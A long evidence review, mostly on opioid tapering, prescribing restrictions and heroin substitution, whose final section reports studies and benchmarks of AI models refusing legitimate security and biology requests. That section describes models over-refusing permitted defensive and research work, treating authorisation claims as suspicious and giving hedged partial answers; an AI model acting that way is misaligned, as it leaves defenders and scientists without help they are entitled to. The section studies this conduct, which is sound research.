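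The risk of death rose steadily with length of treatment, as we would expect if losing a drug that the body depends on is dangerous. It is harder to see why stopping would raise the risk by two-thirds after the shortest treatments, since most people who take opioids for two weeks after an operation are supposed to stop. At least some of the difference probably reflects which patients stopped.

### Were these patients already in danger?

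Suppose a doctor learns that a patient has been taking extra pills and drinking heavily, and starts a taper. Three months later the patient overdoses. The insurance records show an overdose after a taper, but the patient might have overdosed without the taper, perhaps sooner. Researchers call this problem confounding by indication. The reason for a treatment also affects the outcome, so the treatment looks better or worse than it is.

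A randomised trial would remove the problem, because researchers would choose at random who tapered. But overdoses and suicide attempts are rare enough that a trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect a modest effect, and some of them would have to accept a taper they did not want.

Fenton and colleagues compared patients with themselves, which removes the effect of differences that stay fixed, such as a childhood trauma or a long history of depression, but not of things that change. If a patient's marriage breaks down and the doctor tapers the dose because the patient has started drinking, the comparison still counts any harm that follows as an effect of the taper. Requiring a stable year beforehand may make this worse, since it tends to select a calm period in each patient's life as the baseline.

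Nobody had run a trial, so Larochelle and colleagues tried to imitate one using insurance records from 2010 to 2018 for 199,836 people on a stable dose of at least 50 MME. They first excluded anyone with signs of addiction or misuse, such as an earlier overdose, repeated early refills or more than three prescribers. These are the patients a doctor is most likely to taper out of alarm. The researchers then adjusted for age, dose, mental illness, other medicines and general health.

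A patient counted as tapered only after two consecutive months at a dose at least 15% lower. Anyone who overdosed before then would have been left out of the tapered group, which would have made tapering look safer than it was. To avoid this, Larochelle and colleagues made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one to a stable dose, one to a taper and one to an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's real doses no longer matched its assigned plan, and gave extra weight to similar records that remained. An early overdose therefore counted against every plan that the patient's doses still matched.

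Over about 11 months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose and 1.10% of tapered patients had an overdose or a suicidal event, meaning suicidal thoughts or an attempt recorded in their medical records. Tapered patients had roughly 15 extra cases per 10,000 people. Their risk was 1.15 times as high, far below the earlier estimates. The risk also depended heavily on the starting dose.

| Starting dose (MME a day) | Events per 10,000 on a stable dose | Events per 10,000 with a taper | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
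|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 89 | 69 | 62 | −7 (−20 to 10) |
| 90 to 199 | 102 | 123 | 21 (2 to 40) |
| 200 or more | 125 | 164 | 39 (15 to 64) |

The estimated risk for abrupt stops was 1.28%, but this estimate is too uncertain to be much use. Only 1.8% of cases involved an abrupt stop, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in risk to a large rise.

Larochelle and colleagues think that confounding and other biases explain at least part of the larger estimates in earlier work. That is plausible, but their patients also had commercial insurance or a private Medicare plan and no sign of misuse, while earlier researchers had studied veterans and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In Oregon's Medicaid programme, researchers had found 4.5 times the suicide risk after a taper. The insurance records would also miss anyone who died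 at home without seeing a doctor. The average effect for all patients may therefore be larger than 1.15, though it is probably well below the highest earlier estimates.

Canadian evidence also suggests that the starting dose matters. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose among patients in British Columbia without a diagnosed addiction. About 70% of the study's patients had started below 50 MME, so most would have been on too low a dose to enter Agnoli's study.

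Even the reassuring results give little support to mandatory dose limits. Lowering doses was meant to make patients safer, but Larochelle and colleagues found no clear reduction in overdoses or suicidal events at any starting dose.

### What insurance records leave out

Insurance records show that a dose fell, but not who wanted the reduction. A patient who asked for help tapering and a patient whose pharmacy refused the usual prescription look the same in these records. If voluntary tapers are mostly harmless, averaging them with forced ones will understate the harm from forced tapers. Researchers could learn more from a natural experiment, such as comparing patients whose insurer imposed a limit with similar patients whose insurer did not.

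Most of the literature has this weakness. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, reviewed 15 observational studies, with 826,726 participants, that compared tapering with a stable or rising dose. Fourteen relied on administrative data, and the reviewers judged that only ten of the 15 had adjusted appropriately for differences between patients.

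The records also contain no measure of pain. In 2019 about one in 14 American adults had chronic pain that limited their life or work on most days. For some of them, the most direct harm from undertreatment would be more pain, lost work or being unable to leave the house, and none of the large studies described above measured these outcomes. *Prohibition Medicine and the Collapse of Patient Safety*, an essay by the psychiatric nurse Michelle Wyrick, describes patients who were stable for years and became housebound or suicidal after losing their medication. The essay offers no data, so it can't show how common such cases are, but that is no reason to think they are rare.

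Some patients lost their doctor as well. Dowell and colleagues cite cases of clinicians abandoning patients, and Perez and colleagues (2020) linked opioid tapers to doctors later ending care. Without a doctor, patients could also lose access to treatment for depression or addiction.

Suicide is particularly hard to study because severe pain raises the risk whether or not the dose changes. Death investigations in 18 states from 2003 to 2014 found evidence of chronic pain in about 9% of people who died by suicide, which is probably an underestimate. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a plan to work with bereaved relatives and friends to reconstruct individual suicides that followed an opioid reduction. The study could reveal whether the patient had agreed to the taper and what else was happening at the time, but without a comparison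 group it couldn't show how many suicides tapering causes.

### Did patients turn to illicit opioids?

The OxyContin studies mostly concerned people who were already misusing pills. To study patients with prescriptions, Coffin, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain*, interviewed 602 people in San Francisco who had public insurance or none and had taken prescribed opioids for at least three months. Interviewers helped each patient build a timeline from 2012, using events such as a divorce or a local news story to date changes in drug use. Other staff, who had not seen the interviews, took the prescription history from medical charts.

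Compared with patients whose dose did not change, patients whose prescriptions ended had 1.57 times the odds of using heroin more often and 1.75 times the odds of more often using opioid painkillers not prescribed to them. Coffin and colleagues found no clear link between a reduced dose and heroin use, so the danger seems to come mainly from losing the prescription entirely.

They also found that patients used heroin more often after a dose increase (odds ratio 1.67). Worsening pain or rising tolerance might lead a patient both to ask for a higher dose and to use heroin, and some patients may have traded pills for heroin. A similar hidden cause could also explain part of the result for patients whose prescriptions ended.

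Half of the patients had used illicit opioids before the follow-up began. During the follow-up, only nine people used heroin for the first time, and 31 used painkillers without a prescription for the first time. Even if all nine new heroin users were among the 237 patients who had at least one prescription end, they would make up less than 4% of that group. The real share could be higher, because Coffin and colleagues could interview only people who were still alive and willing to come in.

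Wyrick argues that patients who lose their medication look for substitutes, and that this drove the rise in fentanyl deaths. The San Francisco results suggest that a minority of patients did look for substitutes, mostly people who had used illicit opioids before. They offer little evidence that many patients with no such history moved to street drugs. But as with OxyContin, many people can die even if only a small share of patients switch.

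Few of these patients received a safer alternative such as buprenorphine or methadone, long-acting opioids that doctors use to treat addiction. Of the 237 patients who lost a prescription, only five reported starting medication for addiction within a year. Not all of them would have needed it, but half of the whole group had a history of illicit use. *Pharmacological Strategies to Decrease Long-Term Prescription Opioid Use*, a review of 13 studies, found that buprenorphine and methadone improved pain relief and quality of life in long-term prescription opioid users, while tapering had mixed effects on pain. The finding is tentative because many participants dropped out of the studies.

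### The case for lower doses

Doctors had good reasons to prescribe fewer opioids. Dowell and colleagues found that opioids relieved chronic pain slightly better than a placebo over one to six months, and that the relief faded over time. Several non-opioid drugs and treatments such as exercise appeared to work about as well. Patients on higher doses (50 to 90 MME) had slightly less pain than patients on lower doses, but the difference was too small to count as even a small benefit, and they functioned no better.

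A lower dose could benefit a patient who is getting little relief from opioids and running a serious risk. In a 2017 review that Larochelle and colleagues cite, pain, function and quality of life tended to improve after tapering, though the evidence was of low quality.

However, the weak evidence for long-term opioids does not show that they fail. Dowell and colleagues found only one trial that followed opioid patients for a year, and non-opioid drugs had hardly better support, with only eight of 154 trials lasting that long. Averages can also hide a minority of patients who benefit a great deal. And doctors can't predict from trials of starting opioids what will happen to someone who stops after ten years.

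Timing may matter for this reason. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, studied 12,866 members of Kaiser Permanente, a health system that provides both insurance and care, who had recently become long-term users of at least 50 MME a day. Patients who began to taper within three months of reaching that point had about half the overdose risk of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.52). Kaiser had a broad programme to support safer prescribing, which may have helped. But only 75 patients overdosed, and the researchers, who all work for Kaiser, did not report on mental health crises or pain. The result is a good argument for starting to taper early, but it is weak evidence about patients who have taken opioids for many years.

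*Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (Yang, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) used Medicare records to compare people aged 65 and over who had overdosed or died with similar people who had not. Patients whose dose had fallen by more than 40% a month had 26% lower odds of overdose than patients on a steady dose, but 28% higher odds of death from any cause. Patients whose dose had risen had higher odds of both.

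Tapering may not have caused the higher death rate. Yang and colleagues measured doses in the four months before death and recorded a dose of zero for anyone who had filled no opioid prescription in the final month. A dying patient who spent that month in hospital would have filled no prescriptions at a pharmacy, and could be mistaken for someone whose doctor had tapered them quickly.

Tapers go best when patients choose them and have support, though the evidence comes from small and selected groups. *Outcomes of an opioid reduction tool among patients with chronic noncancer pain* describes a programme in which general practices offered patients individual taper plans. Among the 27 patients followed, the median dose fell from 40 to about 15 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day within three months, and pain stayed stable. The practices had approached 366 patients, of whom 116 agreed to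 taper. A fixed dose limit does not let patients decline in this way.

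## What good did opioid restrictions do, and under what conditions?

Some opioid restrictions saved many lives. The clearest success came in five states whose rules were already in force when OxyContin went on sale, before many people depended on the drug. Florida acted much later, but its overdose deaths still fell at first, even though heroin deaths rose. The evidence on state prescription databases is more mixed. Researchers have written far more about deaths than about the pain these policies left untreated.

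### Five states that made OxyContin awkward to prescribe

When Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate prescription programmes. Doctors in these states had to prescribe Schedule II drugs on a state-issued form with three copies. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. California's programme started in 1939 and the other four had started by 1988, so none was a response to OxyContin.

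Doctors disliked the forms because they had to buy them, fill them in by hand and store copies for years, and because they worried that an official might question their judgement. In 2001, more than 40% of California's doctors had not requested any forms, so they could not prescribe Schedule II opioids.

Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used internal Purdue documents from lawsuits to show how much the triplicate rules mattered to the company. Before the launch, Purdue's focus groups found that few doctors in triplicate states would prescribe OxyContin, and the resulting report recommended promoting it only in other states. By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Both groups received almost the same amount of hydrocodone, which the triplicate rules mostly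 did not cover. The gap in OxyContin was therefore probably not just due to doctors in the five triplicate states being warier of opioids in general.

Before 1996, the five states had a higher overdose death rate than the rest of the country, partly because of cocaine, but the rates in both groups were following similar trends. Within a few years of the launch, the other states had the higher rate. The table shows Alpert and colleagues' estimates of how many fewer people would have died of overdoses in the other states if those states had also had triplicate programmes.

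| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001 to 2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

They estimate that with triplicate programmes in place in 1996, the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

The triplicate states had fewer heroin deaths than the other states. If restricting pills always sent people to heroin, we would expect the opposite. Until 2010, the difference in opioid deaths between the two groups came from prescription opioids. Heroin deaths then became lower in the triplicate states too, although that gap was not statistically significant, and a sharp gap in fentanyl deaths followed in 2014. The most natural explanation is that fewer people in the triplicate states had come to depend on OxyContin,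 so fewer needed a substitute when Purdue changed the pill.

Five states is a small sample, and they might have had something else in common. Alpert and colleagues looked for any other five states whose overdose deaths had grown as slowly in all three periods and found none. Location might also explain the slower growth. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) notes that fentanyl deaths remained concentrated east of the Mississippi, and California, Idaho and Texas lie to the west. But the gap in overdose deaths opened long before fentanyl arrived. It also remained when Alpert and colleagues allowed deaths to change differently in each region from year to year, the check missing from Powell and Pacula's work on the new OxyContin pill.

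### Did the forms work, or the lack of marketing?

All five states had dropped their triplicate programmes by 2004, yet their overdose deaths kept growing slowly for at least another decade. Michigan and Indiana had also used triplicate forms but stopped in 1994, two years before the launch. Their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never had the forms. If the forms had created a lasting culture of caution among doctors, Michigan and Indiana should have kept some of the benefit.

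Alpert and colleagues conclude that the main cause was Purdue's marketing. The company aimed its sales visits at doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that started with few prescriptions continued to receive less marketing. From 2013 to 2016, drug-company payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin, such as meals and travel, were 44% to 71% higher per person in the states without triplicate programmes. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no state-level marketing records from the 1990s.

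If this explanation is right, the forms did much of their good by making OxyContin unprofitable to promote. An equally strict rule might achieve far less against a product that is already popular or spreads without a sales force. The study also measures only harm, and doesn't estimate how many patients in California or Texas would have had better pain relief from OxyContin.

### Florida acted late, and deaths still fell

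By the time states acted against pill mills, many people were already misusing opioids or addicted to them, according to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence. Florida was the centre of the pill mill trade. In 2010, it had 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices.

Florida required pain clinics to register from January 2010. Police raided clinics across the state in February 2011, and in July the legislature banned doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices. About 250 clinics had closed by 2013.

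*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) found that overdose deaths in Florida fell from 3,201 in 2010 to 2,666 in 2012. Deaths involving oxycodone halved. Deaths involving heroin rose from 48 to 108, but this increase was much smaller than the drop of 668 in deaths involving opioid painkillers.

Some heroin deaths may be missing from these figures. Heroin breaks down into morphine in the body, so a medical examiner can mistake a heroin death for a morphine death, and morphine deaths rose by 152 over the same two years. Even if heroin caused all 152 additional deaths, the total would still have fallen by 535, because it does not depend on which drug the examiner identified.

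Johnson and colleagues had no comparison state, so they could not rule out other causes, including the new OxyContin pill. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later compared Florida with North Carolina, which had similar opioid death rates but no major reform. According to the radio station WUSF (2015), they estimated that Florida had prevented more than 1,000 deaths over three years, and that opioid deaths fell even when heroin was included.

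Hospital records show a similar pattern, though the effect on heroin overdoses is less certain. *Effect of State Policy Changes in Florida on Opioid-Related Overdoses* (Guy and Zhang, 2020) also used North Carolina as the comparison. It estimated that Florida's policies prevented 13,532 emergency visits and hospital stays for prescription opioid overdoses between October 2011 and September 2015. It found no statistically significant effect on heroin overdoses, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. Taken at face value, the central estimates imply about two more heroin visits and almost five fewer prescription opioid visits per 100,000 people in each quarter by the end of the period.

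All three studies looked at outcomes in Florida, but many of the pill mills' customers came from other states. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths then grew faster in those states than elsewhere. Someone who lost a Florida supplier and later died of heroin in Kentucky would not appear in Florida's figures. The national benefit was therefore probably smaller than the benefit measured in Florida.

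Some of the fall in prescribing might have happened without the crackdown. Opioid shipments in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia declined at about the same time, according to *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida*, although these states introduced their monitoring programmes in different years. The comparison with North Carolina accounts for this only if, without the crackdown, prescribing in Florida would have changed much as it did in North Carolina.

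Adam Soliman's *Disrupting drug markets* offers a broader test by studying action against individual doctors. About 1% of opioid prescribers accounted for almost half of all doses, according to the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025). Soliman found that action against one doctor reduced opioid dispensing in the county by 10%, and that the effect grew over time. Some existing users switched to heroin, but total overdose deaths fell. This is the best evidence that a restriction can save lives even when it leads some users to switch to another drug.

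After Florida's initial success, overdose deaths there rose to almost three times their 2012 level. The state recorded 7,827 in 2022, most of them from fentanyl, according to *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder*, a review published in 2026. But fentanyl also spread through states that had done much less about pill mills, so the rise doesn't show that Florida would have been better off leaving the clinics open.

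### Prescription monitoring and the supply of heroin

Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) studied opioid use in Medicare. Alpert and colleagues report their finding that prescription monitoring programmes reduced prescribing when states required doctors to check the database, but had muted effects when checking was optional.

A 2020 paper by Abby Alpert and two other economists attributes a large share of this reduction to the extra work of checking the database, rather than to what doctors learned from it. That is worrying because extra work discourages prescribing to anyone, including patients who need the drug, whereas information about overlapping prescriptions helps doctors decide which patients to refuse.

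Monitoring may also have pushed some people to illicit drugs. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links state laws that controlled supply to less misuse of prescription opioids, fewer deaths from them and more people taking medication for addiction. But it also reports that deaths from heroin, fentanyl and cocaine rose after states passed laws on monitoring and pain clinics.

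These deaths also rose after states made it easier to get naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. This may be because states passed such laws when their overdose problem was already getting worse, which seems more likely than naloxone making some people take more risks. The timing of the monitoring laws could have the same explanation. Results also depend heavily on which date researchers treat as the start of a programme, and researchers often disagree about that date.

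Whether people switch to heroin seems to depend on how easily they can get heroin or treatment. Kim, KC and Liu found no significant shift to heroin where heroin was scarce and treatment capacity was high. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it which of the two conditions mattered more.

For *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (2022), Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues interviewed 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin who used heroin or fentanyl, or misused prescription opioids. They said pills became scarcer and more expensive from about 2010 to 2016, which hastened their move to heroin or fentanyl. Of those who had started with prescription opioids, 83% eventually switched. In Kentucky, only 9 of the 20 in rural areas did, compared with all 10 in urban areas.

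The researchers suggest that heroin may have been harder to find in rural Kentucky, though people there told them it was widely available. These percentages are also weak evidence of the share of people who switched in the wider population. The team found its first participants through treatment centres and services for people who use drugs, and interviewed only people who had used opioids illicitly in the past six months. This excluded anyone who had given up when pills became scarce.

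### Why deaths can rise first and fall later

After opioid restrictions take effect, people who are already dependent may switch to heroin within weeks, while the benefit of preventing new cases of dependence builds up over years.

Suppose a new prescribing limit immediately pushes 100 dependent people to heroin and prevents 50 people a year from becoming addicted. After one year, the limit has endangered twice as many people as it has protected. After ten years, it has protected 500. Accurate evaluations at one year and at ten years could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

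In *Modeling Health Benefits and Harms of Public Policy Responses*, Pitt, Humphreys and Brandeau (2018) projected the effects of 11 policies in the United States from 2016 to 2025. They used a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups and estimates how many people move between them in each period. Epidemiologists often use this method to study infectious diseases. In this model, the number of people with opioid prescriptions affected how many became addicted, and some of those people later moved to heroin. The researchers represented each policy by changing the rates at which people moved between groups.

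Different restrictions on opioid supply had very different effects, according to The Hospitalist. Prescribing fewer opioids for acute pain raised opioid deaths over five years but lowered them over ten. Prescribing less to patients whose pain was becoming chronic and helping people dispose of leftover pills each reduced total deaths within five years, and more strongly over ten. Moving opioids to a stricter legal schedule, as the DEA had done with hydrocodone, raised heroin deaths by 45.6% over five years, the largest such increase for any policy.

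Policies aimed at people who were already addicted helped from the start. Wider access to naloxone prevented 4% of addiction deaths over five years, a small effect but larger than that of any other policy. Combining policies did not have a large effect either. Healio's *Model shows best policies to curb the opioid epidemic* (2018) reports that a 25% cut in prescriptions, together with more naloxone and methadone treatment, would have prevented about 6,000 overdose deaths over ten years.

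Keith Humphreys, one of the three researchers and a former White House drug policy adviser, argued that short-term deaths were no reason to rule out prescribing limits, because fewer people would start on prescription opioids in the long run. The Incidental Economist's *The Opioid Dilemma* (2019) adds that up to 80% of American heroin users had previously used prescription opioids. That figure describes past users, however, and Dickson-Gomez and colleagues note that a growing number of people since 2005 had started with heroin rather than pills. As more people start with heroin, limits on pills prevent fewer new addictions in the long run.

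The simulation should carry less weight than the studies of real policies because Pitt and colleagues had to base many assumptions on the opinions of clinicians and scientists. They also warned that the epidemic was changing unpredictably. The model is most useful for showing that a policy's effect can switch between benefit and harm over time. It can't reliably predict when the switch would occur, especially now that fentanyl has largely replaced heroin.

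### Treatment as a brake on substitution

People who lose their supply of pills have less reason to buy heroin if a doctor offers them methadone or buprenorphine, which prevent withdrawal and come in known doses, unlike street drugs. Margaret Brandeau, who worked on the simulation, told Healio that the country had to reduce prescriptions and expand treatment at the same time, because some addicted people would otherwise turn to heroin.

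The United States restricted addiction treatment while it was limiting opioid prescriptions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in a 2019 paper that only about 5% of doctors were licensed to prescribe buprenorphine, and that the law capped how many patients each could treat. The number of facilities dispensing methadone had also fallen by about 20% after federal oversight changed in 2001. In Coffin and colleagues' San Francisco study, few patients who lost an opioid prescription started medication for addiction.

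France took the opposite approach in 1995, when it let doctors prescribe buprenorphine without special licences or limits on patient numbers. Heroin deaths fell fivefold, and Cato cites an estimate that the policy saved 3,900 lives. Other things may have changed in France at the same time, but the fall was large enough that the policy's effect is hard to dismiss.

This is strong evidence for treatment, but weaker evidence that treatment would have prevented substitution after an American prescribing restriction. France expanded access to treatment for people who used heroin without cutting off a supply of pills. The case for combining prescribing restrictions with treatment rests on the simulation, the finding by Kim, KC and Liu, and the plausible idea that people with a safe supply don't need a dangerous one.

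### Did restrictions cause the epidemic?

The Cato Institute disputes the usual account. It argues that doctors gave opioids to more patients from the 1990s, and that many of those patients wanted the drugs for longer than their prescriptions lasted. Because the law limited legal access, they bought pills or heroin from illicit sellers and could not judge the dose. The institute therefore wants fewer restrictions on prescribing, an end to raids on pill mills, and perhaps the sale of opioids without a prescription. It acknowledges that it can't measure the effect of particular policies and that the evidence is not conclusive.

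The main statistical argument that the restrictions backfired is that opioid deaths rose faster after prescribing began to fall in 2011. The research on OxyContin and heroin supports part of this argument. But suppliers had their own reason to switch to fentanyl, which Brookings estimates was about 99% cheaper per dose than heroin at the point of import. We can't separate the effect of prescribing rules from that of a much cheaper drug by looking at a national trend.

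The triplicate states are the hardest case for Cato to explain. They had the strictest controls when OxyContin arrived, and for two decades they had far fewer overdose deaths, although Cato's argument implies they should have had more. This evidence came out after Cato's paper. Florida also counts against Cato's argument, at least in the short run, because total overdose deaths fell after the pill mills closed. So does Soliman's finding, because it includes the deaths of people who switched to heroin.

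Cato's better argument against the claim that restrictions are worthwhile because they prevent new addictions is that heroin is much more dangerous than other opioids. Cato calculates that about ten times as many people used other opioids as used heroin in 2017, while the two groups had roughly equal numbers of overdose deaths. If heroin is that much more dangerous, a restriction would have to keep many people off pills to offset the harm from each person who switches to heroin. Evans and colleagues put the difference in risk at a little over threefold, which makes the restriction easier to justify, but even then switching does a lot of harm when the policy arrives after millions of people are already using the drug.

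"More restrictions, more deaths" may therefore fairly describe some American policy after 2010, particularly where heroin was easy to find and treatment was not. It is a poor description of the 1990s, when a cumbersome paper form kept OxyContin from becoming common in five states. These studies also don't support selling opioids over the counter, because the successful French policy put more people in touch with doctors, and over-the-counter sales would let people bypass them.

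## How often do AI systems refuse legitimate dual-use work?

AI systems rarely refuse ordinary requests, but they refuse requests from people who work in security or biology much more often. Published refusal rates for legitimate requests in these fields range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and who decided which requests were legitimate. Nearly all of these rates come from test prompts, so they are a poor guide to how much real work people have lost.

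### Who decides that a request is legitimate?

To measure over-refusal, researchers need requests that a model should answer. Some write test prompts and ask experts to approve them. Others collect questions from people whose purpose they already know, such as students in a supervised competition. An AI company can also sample its users' conversations and use another AI model to pick out the harmless ones.

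All of these labels are open to dispute. A researcher who knows that a student is defending a practice network will count every question from the student as legitimate, but the model receives only the text of those questions.

Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal also depends on the provider's policy. If a company decides not to offer the general public help with virology, a model that turns away a vaccine researcher is following the policy, so this is not over-refusal. The researcher still goes without help, which is undertreatment. A company could therefore reduce its over-refusal rate to zero just by writing a stricter policy.

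A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts, lets researchers ask many models the same questions. But whoever writes the prompts decides how many are easy, and the mix may be very different from what a virologist asks at work. Real user traffic reflects what people actually ask, but usually only the provider can see it, and it leaves out people who have stopped asking.

An average over all users can also hide a high refusal rate in one profession. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from someone analysing malware (malicious software), and that a model refuses a third of those requests and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate would be only about 0.03%, but no malware analyst could rely on the model.

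### Students defending a network under attack

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-question conversations between these students and three AI models. The study came out in March 2026, but the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) all date from 2024.

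The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a system harder to attack, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. They refused 22.7% of requests about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs.

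The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57 when it was given only whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation, and 0.83 when it was given a numerical representation of the whole request. The models therefore seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning resembled an attack, rather than simply filtering for keywords. This is a problem for defenders, who can hardly ask how to stop an attack without describing it.

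Some students told the model that they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the "blue team", the defending side. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a claim. When the researchers used an AI model to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

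Anyone can type an explanation of what their work is for, so there is good reason for a model not to rely on it, but much less reason to treat a request as more suspicious because it includes one.

The authorisation finding is based on fewer cases than the size of the dataset suggests. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. The rewriting test may also overstate the improvement. The researchers describe rewriting requests that the models had refused, but a model may answer a request on the second attempt even if the wording hasn't changed, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

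The reported refusal rates are probably overestimates. A program labelled the responses by searching for phrases such as "could be used for", which might easily appear in a full and helpful answer. When three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion for system hardening, the refusal rate there would be about 31% rather than 43.8%, which would still be a serious obstacle for a team under attack.

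It is harder to say whether the models made bad decisions given the information they had. One student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds, for a competition try-out. The purpose was legitimate, but a cautious stranger might well have refused too. The dataset contains no requests from real attackers, so it can't show how well the models refuse them.

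### BioTIER's three levels of biological risk

Biosecurity researchers have built tests for both refusing too much and refusing too little. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research organisation SecureBio. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets.

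- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very narrow range of the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to get around the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA. A model should refuse these for general users, and only specially vetted biosecurity testers should have access.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers legitimate research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. A model should refuse these for the public but answer verified researchers.
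- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects. A model should always answer these.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's Claude models, which were also the best at refusing the dangerous prompts. The table combines the first two sets as "high-risk".

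| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (May 2026) | 80.2% | 95.3% to 97.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July 2026) | 73.5% | Within about 2 points of May |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May 2026) | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* finds that "a model can improve safety without over-refusing," and the two rows for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro support this. Between May and July, the model went from refusing fewer than half of the high-risk prompts to refusing almost three-quarters, and it answered nearly as many harmless ones as before. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter in Google's programming interface, which had produced none in May.

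This is convincing for a model that starts with weak safeguards, but it does not show that a model with strong safeguards can learn to refuse the remaining high-risk prompts without also refusing more harmless ones. All eight models that refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts also refused more than 10% of the harmless ones. Their mistakes clustered around questions close to the boundary of risk, which suggests that better filters could avoid many of them, though no model in the study had yet done so.

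Later results look similar for other models. The 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, answered between 97.2% and 100% of BioTIER's harmless prompts. Among OpenAI's models in the original study, GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more, while o3, o3-pro and GPT-5 nano answered slightly fewer.

But these scores may overstate how well the models serve legitimate scientists. The harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk ones, while a working scientist's requests are often long, technical and detailed. BioTIER also counts a partial answer as an answer. Most importantly, it treats refusing a dual-use request as correct, because it tests the service that an unverified member of the public would receive. If a model refused to help a virologist without special access on a whole project, its score would therefore rise.

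### Another benchmark gives a different answer

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 biology research prompts, written in groups of three. The prompts in each group share the same framing but rise in risk from benign to borderline to dual-use, so differences in refusals within a group should reflect the risk rather than the subject or style. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

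A high refusal rate doesn't make a model well calibrated, since a model that refuses everything will catch every dangerous request. RefusalBench therefore scores models with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of clearly dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing has a J of 0, and a perfect model has a J of 1. The public *RefusalBench* tracker lists nine models that refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Of these, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% of benign prompts, which implies a J of at least 0.92. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, refused 91%, which implies a J of at most 0.09.

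The figure for Kimi is surprising because the same model answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in BioTIER. The two teams wrote different prompts and defined refusals differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. Given a gap this large, a single benchmark isn't a reliable estimate of how often a model refuses legitimate biology requests.

The two benchmarks agree better on Claude Opus 4.7, which did poorly on both. Weidener and Brkić found that its J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement at detecting dual-use requests. They also checked 18 models for hedged, partial answers to dual-use prompts and found them in half. A test that records only "refused" or "answered" will miss what a scientist loses by getting a vague answer.

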